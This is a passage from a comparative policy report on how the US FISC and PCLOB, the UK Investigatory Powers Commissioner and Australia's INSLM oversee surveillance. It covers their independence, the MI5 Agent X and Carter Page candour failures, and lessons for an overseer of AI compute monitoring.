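Officials make most of IPCO's decisions without a minister or a judge. Police forces and other authorities often request "communications data", which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The IPC delegates the decision on most of these requests to trained IPCO officials, who work independently of the authority that wants the data. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records more than 300,000 authorized applications and warrants for the year, most of them for communications data.

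This is probably the closest British parallel to a demand for a cloud customer's file, because billing records and log-in times look much more like communications data than like the text of an email. A country that copied the British system closely would send such demands to a trained official and reserve its judges for technical inspections that expose code or data.

The IPC also checks what agencies do after they have permission. IPCO's inspectors carried out 393 inspections in 2024, across about 600 public authorities, including intelligence agencies, police forces, councils and prisons. They check whether staff follow the rules and store material safely. Computer Weekly points out that inspectors can tell the Judicial Commissioners what they find, which may make a commissioner warier of the next application from the same authority. The FISC has no inspectors and relies largely on the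 government to report its own mistakes.

Governments have repeatedly added to the IPC's job since 2017. The IPC now also oversees how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose flaws it finds in technology, and how British authorities use a data-sharing agreement with the US. Ministers and Parliament can therefore give an existing overseer a new subject without building another institution, though IPCO complains that it received no extra money for the added duties.

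### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The PCLOB might examine the program under which the FBI collected thousands of people's messages, and tell Congress that the program was illegal or unwise. It would have no say in whether the FBI could read the engineer's email.

The 9/11 Commission recommended a civil liberties oversight board in 2004 because the government was taking on so much new power. Congress created the board that year inside the president's office. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the board's failure in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and a member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. In 2007 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch.

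The rebuilt board has five seats, and only the chair works full-time. The president nominates members for six-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. Members must have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, and they cannot hold another federal job while they serve.

The board advises the president, agencies and Congress on proposed counterterrorism laws and policies, and it reviews what agencies already do. Under the statute, its members choose which programs to review, though legislators or the president can suggest a subject. After Snowden's leaks in June 2013, a group of senators and President Obama asked the board to look at the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

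The board's members and staff read secret court orders and took classified briefings from the agencies. They also held a public workshop and a hearing, where officials, academics and people from technology companies could disagree publicly. The agencies checked the draft for factual mistakes and classified information. In January 2014 the board published its report, with 12 recommendations and the objections of two members who disagreed with the majority's view that the program was illegal.

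Agencies do not have to obey the board, which cannot stop a program, punish an official or order the deletion of data. It also cannot subpoena a private company's documents itself and must ask the Attorney General to do so. The Attorney General may refuse, but must explain why in writing and notify the judiciary committees of Congress.

The board's influence comes from what it publishes. It reports to Congress and the president at least twice a year, and must list any proposal that the government carried out against its advice. Judges also read its work. The district court notes that in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the board's legal analysis of the phone records program.

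The board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed three members and left only one. It was then working on reports about Section 702 and facial recognition in airports. In court, the government argued that staff and the remaining member could finish projects already under way and publish reports in their own names. Even on that view, the remaining member cannot open a new investigation for the board.

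### Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor

Australia passed dozens of counterterrorism laws in the decade after 2001, many of them in a hurry. In 2010 Parliament created the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) to review them. It modelled the role on the British reviewer of terrorism laws, the post Anderson later held.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) is one person with a small staff. The job was part-time until Jake Blight took office in November 2023 for a three-year term. The Monitor reviews whether a law is still necessary and proportionate to the threat, and whether it protects individual rights. The Monitor can recommend that Parliament change or repeal a law, but only Parliament can do it.

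The Monitor can open an "own-motion" review of a national security law without anyone's permission. The prime minister, the Attorney-General or Parliament's intelligence committee can also refer a matter to the Monitor. Parliament sometimes orders a future review when it passes a law, which is useful when legislators agree to a new power without knowing how police will use it.

The Monitor can take submissions, hold hearings in public or private, demand answers and read material at any level of secrecy. Blight, for example, reviewed police hacking powers under a 2021 law that let the federal police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission disrupt data, take over suspects' online accounts and collect information from criminal networks. He sent the government his report, with 21 recommendations, in July 2025.

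INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose* reports that Blight found the system for issuing the warrants "not fit for purpose". The system grew out of a method used more than a century ago to approve physical searches. Blight wanted retired judges to issue the warrants, with independent technical advice and a "public interest monitor" to test each application. He recommended keeping most of the powers, including all three for the police.

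The government has to present the Monitor's reports to Parliament. Lawyers and journalists can then use them to ask why nothing has changed. In February 2026 the government also tabled its reply to Blight. It agreed that the Criminal Intelligence Commission should lose the power to disrupt data, but it only "noted" his plan for a new warrant system and extended the existing powers, which were about to expire.

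Other Australian institutions, not the Monitor, handle individual cases. If the domestic security service, ASIO, wanted to intercept the engineer's messages, it would ask the Attorney-General, a minister who can sign the warrant without a judge's approval. Federal police would go to a judge or to a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which normally hears appeals against government decisions. Tribunal members had issued every hacking warrant that Blight examined, a practice he called "inappropriate and unsustainable".

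Two other offices carry out inspections. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security examines the intelligence agencies' activities, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects police use of covert powers. Either could examine how officials handled a warrant. The Monitor would review many warrants to learn how the law works in practice, and might ask whether a minister should be able to sign ASIO's warrants alone.

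### Who can bind the government?

A refusal by the FISC or the IPC is legally binding, but it applies only to the request under review. A Judicial Commissioner can block a warrant against the engineer but cannot narrow the Act that allows such warrants. An inspector's recommendation is not binding in the way a refusal is. The PCLOB and the INSLM can consider whether the whole power should exist, but the government can reject their conclusions.

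| Body | Approves in advance | Inspects conduct | Reviews the law | Can bind the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | Yes | Only compliance with its own orders, largely from government reports | Only to decide a case | Yes, in the cases before it |
| IPC | Yes | Yes, across about 600 authorities | Comments on problems but has no general duty to review | Yes on approvals; no on inspectors' recommendations |
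| PCLOB | No | Studies whole programs, not routine files | Yes, for counterterrorism | No |
| INSLM | No | Only to learn how a law works in practice | Yes, for national security and counterterrorism | No |

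## How independent are they of the governments they oversee?

Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court keep their federal judgeships for life even if they refuse the government's applications, but members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can lose their seats two days after an email from the White House. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is hard to dismiss but depends on the Home Office for funding. Australian governments have several times left the post of Independent National Security Legislation Monitor vacant.

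| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove | Who pays | Who sets the remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | The Chief Justice, alone | Up to 7 years, once only | Congress, by impeaching the judge | Congress, through the courts' budget | Congress |
| PCLOB | The president, with the Senate's consent | 6 years, renewable | The president, unless the courts rule otherwise | Congress | Congress |
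| IPC | The prime minister, on the recommendation of the justice minister and senior judges | 3 years, renewable | Both houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions | The Home Office | Parliament, though ministers can make some changes |
| INSLM | The governor-general, on the prime minister's recommendation | Up to 3 years | The governor-general, for misconduct or incapacity | The Attorney-General's Department | Parliament |

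### One person picks the FISC's judges

The Chief Justice appoints the FISC's 11 judges without needing anyone's consent. They must come from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. John Roberts has been Chief Justice since 2005, far longer than a FISC term lasts, so he has chosen every judge now on the court. He also chooses the three judges who hear its appeals.

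The Chief Justice appoints the judges of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Critics objected to this in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to the court. Republican presidents had put 10 of its 11 judges on the federal bench. A group of experts advising President Obama proposed dividing the appointments among all nine Supreme Court justices, and some legislators wanted the chief judges of the regional appeals courts to have a say. Congress reformed the court in 2015 but left the appointments to the Chief Justice.

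Defenders of the arrangement reply that the Chief Justice has no influence over the judges after choosing them. The Senate has already confirmed each judge to a post for life, and the Constitution forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay. FISC terms are not renewable, so a judge doesn't need to please anyone to get another. James Robertson, for example, resigned from the FISC in December 2005, reportedly in protest, just after newspapers revealed that President George W. Bush had let the NSA bypass the court. He kept hearing ordinary cases in Washington for more than four years.

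Tenure protects judges from pressure, as the defenders say, but it doesn't affect how they are chosen for the court. A Chief Justice who always picked judges inclined to trust the intelligence agencies would get a trusting court without pressuring anyone. A judge's party background is only a rough guide to how much the judge trusts the agencies. For example, Reggie Walton, a Republican president's appointee, presided over the FISC in 2013 and 2014 and ruled against President Trump over the PCLOB in 2025.

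Until 2009, the FISC sat in a secure room in the headquarters of the Justice Department, whose lawyers apply for its orders. It now has its own rooms in a federal courthouse a few streets away.

### How the PCLOB lost its quorum

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, giving them two days to resign or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. Neither resigned, and the White House then dismissed them, according to the case record from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

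The board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, left at the same time. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) counts her among the Democrats Trump fired, while The Record describes her departure as already planned. She did not join the lawsuit that followed. Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left.

The board's staff could still work on approved projects, and the board was still publishing material in April 2026. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who that month dismissed the board's report on Section 702 as the product of one member.

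The board had also lost its quorum in earlier years without any dismissals. After Congress rebuilt it in 2007, the old members' terms ended, and the Senate did not confirm enough new ones for a quorum until August 2012. Departures left it without a quorum again for most of 2017 and 2018. A president can still leave seats empty, although the limit on members from one party prevents packing the board with allies.

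### Did Congress protect the members?

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. They had to show that Congress had limited the president's power to dismiss them, and that the Constitution allowed such a limit. The first was difficult to show because the board's statute has no provision on dismissal. The 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

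Judge Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the two men on May 21, 2025. He relied heavily on changes Congress made in 2007, after the White House had rewritten the board's first report. The original law made members "serve at the pleasure of the President" and put the board under his general supervision. Congress deleted both provisions, moved the board out of the president's office and gave members fixed six-year terms. Walton concluded that Congress must have meant to stop the president from dismissing members without cause, and that the Constitution permitted that limit.

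He ordered the board to treat both men as members. LeBlanc could serve until January 29, 2028. Felten's term had expired a few days after his dismissal, but the law lets a member stay for up to a year while waiting for a successor, so he could serve until January 29, 2026 at the latest.

The order was in force for less than six weeks. On July 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit suspended it while the government appealed. The three judges reasoned that board members report only to the president, and that he can remove such officials at will unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. They found no such provision in the board's statute. The PCLOB only analyzes and advises, and while courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal, they have done so only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on compensation claims after the Second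 World War.

LeBlanc and Felten had warned that their dismissal would stop the board from doing its work. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar warnings about two employment agencies and had still let the president keep the dismissed members out of office while their cases continued. They also thought that forcing a president to work with officials he had removed would cause serious harm.

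Under the appeals court's rule, a body that decides cases may get some protection even if Congress forgets to provide it, but a body that can only criticize gets none unless Congress writes it into the law. The second kind of body may need protection most, because it is useful only if it is willing to say unwelcome things. But the rule is easy to satisfy, since Congress could have protected the board with one sentence in 2007. Although Walton's reading fits the history better, the appeals court's fits the text better, and a legislator drafting a new law should assume that judges will follow the text.

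### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

On July 18, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. On October 1, it took the case off its calendar to wait for the Supreme Court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The justices had agreed to hear a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The 1914 law required neglect of duty or bad behavior for a dismissal, but he did not claim either.

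In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that protected Federal Trade Commission members from being removed by the president without cause. Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them for penalties, and the majority treated this work as executive power. The decision also overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had allowed the protection.

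The Court left open whether an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power" can still have protected members. Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. The PCLOB looks much more like an investigative body, since it makes no rules, fines nobody and cannot take a company to court.

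But Congress placed the PCLOB in the executive branch, and advising the president is one of its duties. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president. LeBlanc and Felten must also still show that the 2007 law limited dismissals at all. Their lawyer concentrated on that before an appeals panel in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the lawyer pointed to the board's move out of the president's office and to the words Congress deleted.

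A court victory would now do little for the board itself. Felten held one of the two disputed seats, and his extra year ran out during the litigation. If LeBlanc returned and Williams stayed, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum, and only the president can nominate a third.

Within days of the *Slaughter* decision, Trump fired the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, another bipartisan body, which guides states on how to run elections. Its last Republican resigned, leaving no commissioners. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* quotes a White House official who said the decision allowed the firings. The administration evidently doesn't think that a mainly advisory role protects commissioners from being fired.

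In the United States, the safest course would be to keep the reviewer of compute monitoring out of the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, for example, belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could read BIS's files and publish its findings. It could not give BIS binding orders, because the Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

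### The IPC depends on the Home Office for money

The British government has much less freedom to choose or dismiss its overseer. The prime minister formally appoints the IPC, but can appoint only someone whom the Lord Chancellor (the justice minister) and the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland jointly recommend. The government therefore cannot fill the post without the judges' agreement. The IPC joins the Lord Chancellor and these judges in recommending the other Judicial Commissioners.

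Removing an Investigatory Powers Commissioner normally requires a vote of both houses of Parliament, though the prime minister can act alone in a few cases, such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. A government usually controls the House of Commons, but no party has a majority in the House of Lords, so ministers would have to defend a dismissal publicly before a chamber that might reject it. No government has tried to dismiss a commissioner, so this protection is untested.

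The three-year term is a weaker protection, because a commissioner who wants another one has some reason to avoid displeasing the government, while a FISC judge has none. Britain usually appoints retired judges, which probably reduces the temptation, since most of them have finished their careers and have a reputation to protect. But the law also allows serving judges, and a single longer term would make it matter less whether appointees are retired.

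Funding is the government's most obvious means of influence over the IPC. The Home Secretary signs many of the warrants that Judicial Commissioners can refuse, and the Home Office funds their office, IPCO. The Investigatory Powers Act requires the government to consult the IPC and then provide staff and premises, but the Treasury must approve the number of staff. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before and a larger cut after inflation.

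The number of Judicial Commissioners has also dropped from 15 to 13. The Act lets the prime minister decide how many are needed. If the volume of warrants stayed the same, each remaining commissioner would have about 15% more to read. A commissioner with less time may ask fewer questions about an application, even if nobody has tried to influence the decision.

There is no public evidence that the Home Office cut the budget to punish a refusal, and many public bodies have had to save money. But when the department under review sets the budget, an outsider cannot easily tell an ordinary cut from a punitive one. Britain has a better arrangement for its public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, whose budget goes to a commission of members of Parliament for approval. Parliament could set up the same arrangement for IPCO.

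Ministers can also alter some of the IPC's duties by regulation, with Parliament's consent, but the Act does not let them remove a commissioner's power to approve or cancel a warrant this way. Ending the double lock would require a new Act.

### Australia nearly abolished its Monitor

Australia's governor-general, the monarch's representative, appoints the Monitor on the prime minister's recommendation. The prime minister has to consult the leader of the opposition first, but the opposition leader cannot veto the choice. Once in office, the Monitor can lose the post only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. These rules protect a sitting Monitor fairly well, but they didn't protect the office itself.

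In March 2014 Tony Abbott's government in Australia introduced a bill to abolish the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) as part of a campaign against red tape. The first Monitor, Bret Walker, was finishing his term and had complained that the government was not responding to his recommendations. Abbott's ministers argued that the office was unnecessary because other bodies also reviewed security laws.

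The bill to abolish the Monitor never passed. Islamic State was seizing territory in Iraq and Syria and recruiting Australians, and the government wanted new counterterrorism powers. Abolishing the reviewer of such powers had become hard to defend, so the government dropped the plan. But it left the post vacant until December, when it appointed Roger Gyles as acting Monitor. Parliament passed two major security laws during the vacancy, when legislators could have made most use of a Monitor's advice.

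The post was vacant again for several months in 2016 and 2017, and in 2023 before Jake Blight took office. He served full time, which gave him more hours for the work than Walker had, but he had no more security at the end of his term. The government received his criticism of the hacking warrants about 16 months before that term was due to finish, and the ministers who read it would also decide whether to recommend him for another.

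A Monitor could soften reports in the last year of a term, though there is no sign that Blight did. The office also gets its resources from the Attorney-General's Department, and the Attorney-General signs ASIO's interception warrants. Like IPCO, the INSLM therefore relies on a department with a direct interest in what the office finds.

### Why some seats stay empty

The FISC's protections have proved the most secure because the Constitution guarantees them. The PCLOB's members relied largely on custom for theirs. Earlier presidents had not dismissed members of the other party, and neither Congress nor the members had needed to find out whether the law would prevent such dismissals. Australia's Monitor survived mostly because events made it embarrassing to abolish.

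How long vacancies last has depended on whether the government needs the overseer's signature. The FBI could not get most of its wiretap orders without FISC judges, and MI5's warrants could not take effect without Judicial Commissioners. When COVID-19 threatened to keep commissioners from work in March 2020, Parliament quickly passed an emergency law that allowed temporary ones. The PCLOB, by contrast, spent more than four years without a quorum after 2007, while the agencies it was supposed to review kept operating.

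A government can therefore prevent after-the-fact review of compute monitoring just by being slow to appoint a reviewer. Congress could suspend BIS's power to demand customers' records whenever the reviewer's seat has been empty for, say, 90 days. This would give officials who want the records a reason to press for an appointment. It would also let senators who oppose monitoring shut it down by blocking a nominee, so the law would need to let a retired judge fill the seat until someone is confirmed.

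## What secret material can they see, and can they judge it?

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor can both demand secret documents. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a right to see agencies' files, but it needs the Attorney General's help to obtain material from an unwilling company. Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court mostly read what the government submits.

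An overseer with a right to see an agency's documents can still be given a false account of them. Officials have given both the American court and the British commissioner false information in the past decade. Even an overseer with a complete and accurate file may not understand the technology well enough to judge its contents.

### Who can demand what?

Australia's Monitor can compel answers as well as documents, according to INSLM, and refusing is a criminal offense.

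In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act requires officials to give the Judicial Commissioners whatever documents and information the commissioners need for their work. Telecommunications companies covered by the Act have the same duty, so a commissioner can compare an agency's account with a company's.

Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, has also used this power to change what agencies put in their paperwork. Under an agreement with the US, British agencies can obtain stored messages from American companies, and some companies return several years' worth. An ordinary interception warrant covers future communications for up to six months. MI5 argued that a commissioner only had to consider whether it was right to target the person. Leveson thought the commissioner also needed to know how far back the request went. According to IPCO, he ended the argument by formally requiring every agency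 to state the period its request covers.

The PCLOB's access has improved since Congress created it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes that the 2004 law let the intelligence director or the Attorney General withhold files to protect national security or current operations. Congress dropped those exceptions when it rebuilt the board in 2007, though it later excluded covert action. If an agency refuses a request, the board can complain to the agency's head, who must provide the material. But Congress twice declined to let the board issue subpoenas to people outside the government.

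A FISC judge can ask the government for more information and question its witnesses, but the court has no inspectors, so it has few ways to learn what an application omits.

| Body | Government files | Information held by companies |
|---|---|---|
| FISC | What the government files, and more if the judge asks | Mostly through the government |
| IPC | Whatever the Commissioner requires for the job | Directly, from companies the Act covers |
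| PCLOB | Relevant records, except on covert action | By consent, or by a subpoena from the Attorney General |
| INSLM | Relevant material at any classification | Directly, by compelling evidence |

### The Foreign Office refusal

As far as IPCO's records show, the Foreign Office is the only public authority to have refused the IPC a document. During an inspection in November 2023, inspectors noticed that some applications for permission to do otherwise unlawful things abroad cited assessments that the inspectors had not seen. IPCO asked for the assessments, and Foreign Office officials refused to provide them.

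The dispute went up to the Foreign Secretary. On July 3, 2024, the day before a general election, he formally refused to hand over the documents. He considered them outside IPCO's remit and thought a summary of his conclusions was enough. Leveson reviewed the matter himself and decided the Foreign Secretary was wrong. He sent the new Foreign Secretary his analysis and a formal demand under his legal powers, and received the documents in September. When he later asked for similar documents, the department promptly handed them over.

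The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) insists that it decides which documents are relevant. It did get the assessments, which supports that view, but this took ten months, and a change of government happened to remove the minister who had refused. No court tested IPCO's position. An overseer with a weaker statute might have had to accept the summary instead. IPCO knew to ask for the assessments only because the applications mentioned them by name.

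### One-sided hearings

In an ordinary trial, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But when the FBI asks the FISC for a wiretap, the target cannot attend, because a suspect who knew about the wiretap would stop talking. The judge hears from only one side, in what lawyers call an *ex parte* hearing. A Judicial Commissioner reviewing a British warrant is in much the same position.

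The side that is present has extra duties, which are meant to compensate for the other side's absence. Under the duty of candor in American lawyers' professional rules, a lawyer in an ex parte hearing must tell the judge all the important facts, including those that weaken the application. The FISC's rules also require the government to tell the court immediately if it discovers that it misstated or left out an important fact.

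But the lawyer usually depends on other people for those facts. A Justice Department lawyer can be honest with the judge and still mislead the court if an FBI agent has left something out.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-documented American failure of this kind. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia. It obtained a FISC order in October 2016 and three renewals, each from a different judge, and monitored him for almost a year. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

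The FBI's applications made Page look more suspicious than the government's own information did. Another US agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and that he had told the agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications left this out. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source". The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, without telling the judges that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of them.

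Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had deliberately misled the court, but he called their explanations unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two orders had lacked a sufficient basis. Horowitz's team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, which a judge on duty for a week could not have done.

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a "Woods file" with a document to support each factual statement in an application. His auditors selected 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. In the other 25, the auditors found an average of about 20 apparent errors or poorly supported statements per application, and about 65 in the worst.

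The final audit, in September 2021, found more than 400 breaches of the Woods procedure in the 29 applications. The government reported 209 errors in those applications to the court, but considered only four of them material. Of more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020, about 180 had missing or incomplete files.

The audit suggests that the FBI kept careless records, and that most of its mistakes were too small to affect a ruling. But a Woods file only supports the claims made in the application, so checking one would not reveal facts that an agent left out. Such omissions were the main problem in the Page case, and the low number of material errors in the audit does not rule them out elsewhere.

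### MI5's false evidence about Agent X

MI5's false account of its dealings with a BBC journalist misled judges, security-cleared lawyers and the IPC. The journalist, Daniel De Simone, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist who was also an MI5 informant. The man, whom the courts call "Agent X", had used his MI5 connection to terrorize a former partner, known as Beth. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications phoned De Simone to discourage him from running the story and confirmed that X was an informant, although MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny whether someone is one.

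In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. A senior MI5 officer gave evidence that MI5 had followed its usual policy with De Simone. This evidence was false, which mattered because MI5's conduct toward the BBC affected how much of the case the judge should hear in secret (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025, *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*).

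The High Court appointed "special advocates", a safeguard the FISC usually lacks. These are security-cleared lawyers who represent a party's interests in hearings the party cannot attend. When they asked for MI5's notes of the calls, MI5 repeated its false account. MI5 relied on the same account when Beth took it to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, and again when she challenged one of the tribunal's rulings in the High Court.

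IPCO's inspectors examined the case in August 2022 and correctly concluded from MI5's own records that MI5 had told the BBC about X. According to IPCO (2025), MI5 received a draft of the inspection report in February 2023, to check the facts, and insisted that the inspectors were wrong. IPCO asked in April for records made at the time, and Leveson asked again in writing in December. MI5 had none that supported its account, so it sent copies of its High Court evidence. IPCO then removed the finding from its report.

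MI5 had, in effect, supported a false statement with a copy of the same statement. IPCO says it also relied on the fact that De Simone's witness statement did not claim MI5 had confirmed X's role. In *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, De Simone complains that the final report went further and wrongly said his statement confirmed that there had been no disclosure. In fact, he had told the court that MI5's account of the calls differed from his memory in several respects, which should have made IPCO more cautious.

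In IPCO's defense, its main concern was how MI5 had managed X, and it didn't drop that criticism. It considered the missing records a serious failure regardless of what MI5 had told the BBC, and it strengthened its finding about them.

De Simone's notes and recordings of the calls exposed the false account. MI5 and the Attorney General admitted the truth in January 2025. MI5 had commissioned two investigations, which attributed the false account to mistakes and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. Carr and her colleagues ruled in July that both investigations had serious procedural flaws, and recommended a new investigation under the IPC.

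The prime minister ordered that investigation, and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. MI5 cooperated, but relevant material was still turning up in December 2025, which IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* calls "surprising". Goldring reported in July 2026. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarizes his finding of "serious and systemic failures". The officer who confirmed X's role knew what he had done and did not report it. Others in MI5 also knew. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to the evidence understood the duty of candor, and had not explained it.

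Goldring is harsher about individual officers. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, he found that the officer who had spoken to De Simone "repeatedly told lies". That officer's successor then shut down attempts by the team handling X to warn that MI5 had broken its policy.

The government promised tighter oversight of MI5 on the day the report came out, according to Lawless (2026), in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*. But on November 3 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, and no court has yet punished anyone for misleading it. Police could still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, according to Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026).

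Carr and colleagues write that all these safeguards depend on "high standards of candour" from the agencies. That is accurate for the British system, but it also shows why an overseer needs sources outside the agency. IPCO had a strong legal right to MI5's documents, and its inspectors read them correctly, but it still backed down because MI5 was confident and IPCO had no recording of the calls.

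### Who explains the technology?

Since 2015 the FISC has been able to call on a list of outside advisers known as *amici curiae*, or "friends of the court", which must include at least five people. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. It can also appoint one in any other case, for example to explain technology.

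In 2024 Congress also required the court to appoint an amicus for its yearly review of Section 702 certifications, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. Where possible, these amici should understand both civil liberties and intelligence collection. The Senate rejected a broader amendment that would have brought amici into more cases about individuals. Section 702 has lapsed, so the new requirement will have little effect unless Congress renews the program.

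An amicus can tell a judge that the government has misread the law or misunderstood a piece of software. But amici work from the papers the court gives them and have no power to search the FBI's files. In the Page case, an amicus might have questioned the FBI's reliance on Steele, but would probably not have discovered Page's past work with another agency.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act requires the IPC to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises commissioners on changing technology and on ways to use surveillance powers with less intrusion. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, chairs the panel, and the other members have worked in universities, government and industry. In 2024 members joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and three police bodies to see the agencies' systems for themselves.

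The panel also helped IPCO decide which uses of AI to inspect. IPCO looks at AI that agencies use to prepare applications, analyze intercepted data or decide what to delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. Judging what an AI company's data center is doing is a different task. The panel's stated priorities are future telephone networks and AI's effect on proportionality, so IPCO would probably need to recruit people who know about chips to do it.

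Jake Blight's 2025 plan for Australian hacking warrants also included independent technical advice. The PCLOB has no standing technical panel, but Edward Felten, one of the members Trump dismissed, is a computer scientist. A five-seat board can easily lose much of its technical knowledge when one member leaves.

### Testing a claim about a workload

An overseer of compute monitoring would have to judge claims that sound more certain than they are. Suppose an agency wants to inspect a customer's workload because a classifier based on power use and network traffic indicates that the customer is training a large model. The agency tells the overseer that the classifier is right 95% of the time, but Ansari reported that figure for cooperative tests.

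In the invented country with 2,000 cloud customers, suppose that 20 are training large models. If the classifier is 95% accurate for both groups, it will correctly flag 19 of them. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the other 1,980, or 99 customers. The chance that a flagged customer is really training a large model is then

$$\frac{19}{19 + 99} \approx 16\%.$$

About five in six flagged customers are doing something else. The official's 95% figure is accurate, but a judge without technical help could easily take it to mean that the agency was almost certainly right about this customer.

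An engineer working for the overseer could test the classifier by having a cloud provider run a mixture of jobs, such as training runs and scientific simulations. The agency would have to identify each job without being told what it was. Some of the jobs should imitate a customer trying to hide a training run, since the 95% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect one.

The overseer could also get the customer's bills and power readings directly from the cloud provider. If the agency reports that the customer rented 40,000 chips and the bill lists 4,000, one of those figures is wrong. Compute monitoring has an advantage over the Agent X case because a company usually holds its own copy of the evidence. The provider may still have reasons to mislead, particularly if it competes with the customer, and its records can't establish what the code does. To determine that,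 the overseer's engineer would have to examine the same technical evidence as the agency.

Carr and her colleagues' guidance on evidence from agencies would also be useful for compute monitoring. They said a statement should come from the person who knows the facts best, or should name the people who supplied the facts and explain how those facts were checked. In a compute case, the statement would come from the engineer who took the power readings, or at least name that engineer.

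### Access to company secrets

Compute records can contain both government secrets and companies' trade secrets, and a security clearance covers only the government's. US law protects trade secrets, and the Export Control Reform Act restricts who can see the information companies give BIS. A new American overseer would therefore need a clear right to see those files. It should also be able to demand records directly from cloud providers, as the IPC can from telecommunications companies. If it had to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena, as the PCLOB does, the government could stop it from checking the government's account against the providers' records.

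Companies would want to know who was reading their secrets. Many of the people who understand AI data centers best work for chipmakers, cloud providers or AI developers, and an adviser who learned a rival's training plans would still know them after returning to work. The overseer could employ its own engineers, bar them from cases involving recent employers and make them wait before joining a competitor. These rules would make it harder to recruit engineers, especially at public-sector salaries.

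The overseer might not need many engineers, though. The agency in the invented country takes 165 actions each year, and the 12 technical inspections among them would need the closest technical review. Most of the 150 demands for customer records concern bills, hardware and log-in times, which a judge can usually understand with occasional help.

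## How often have they stopped or changed what agencies do?

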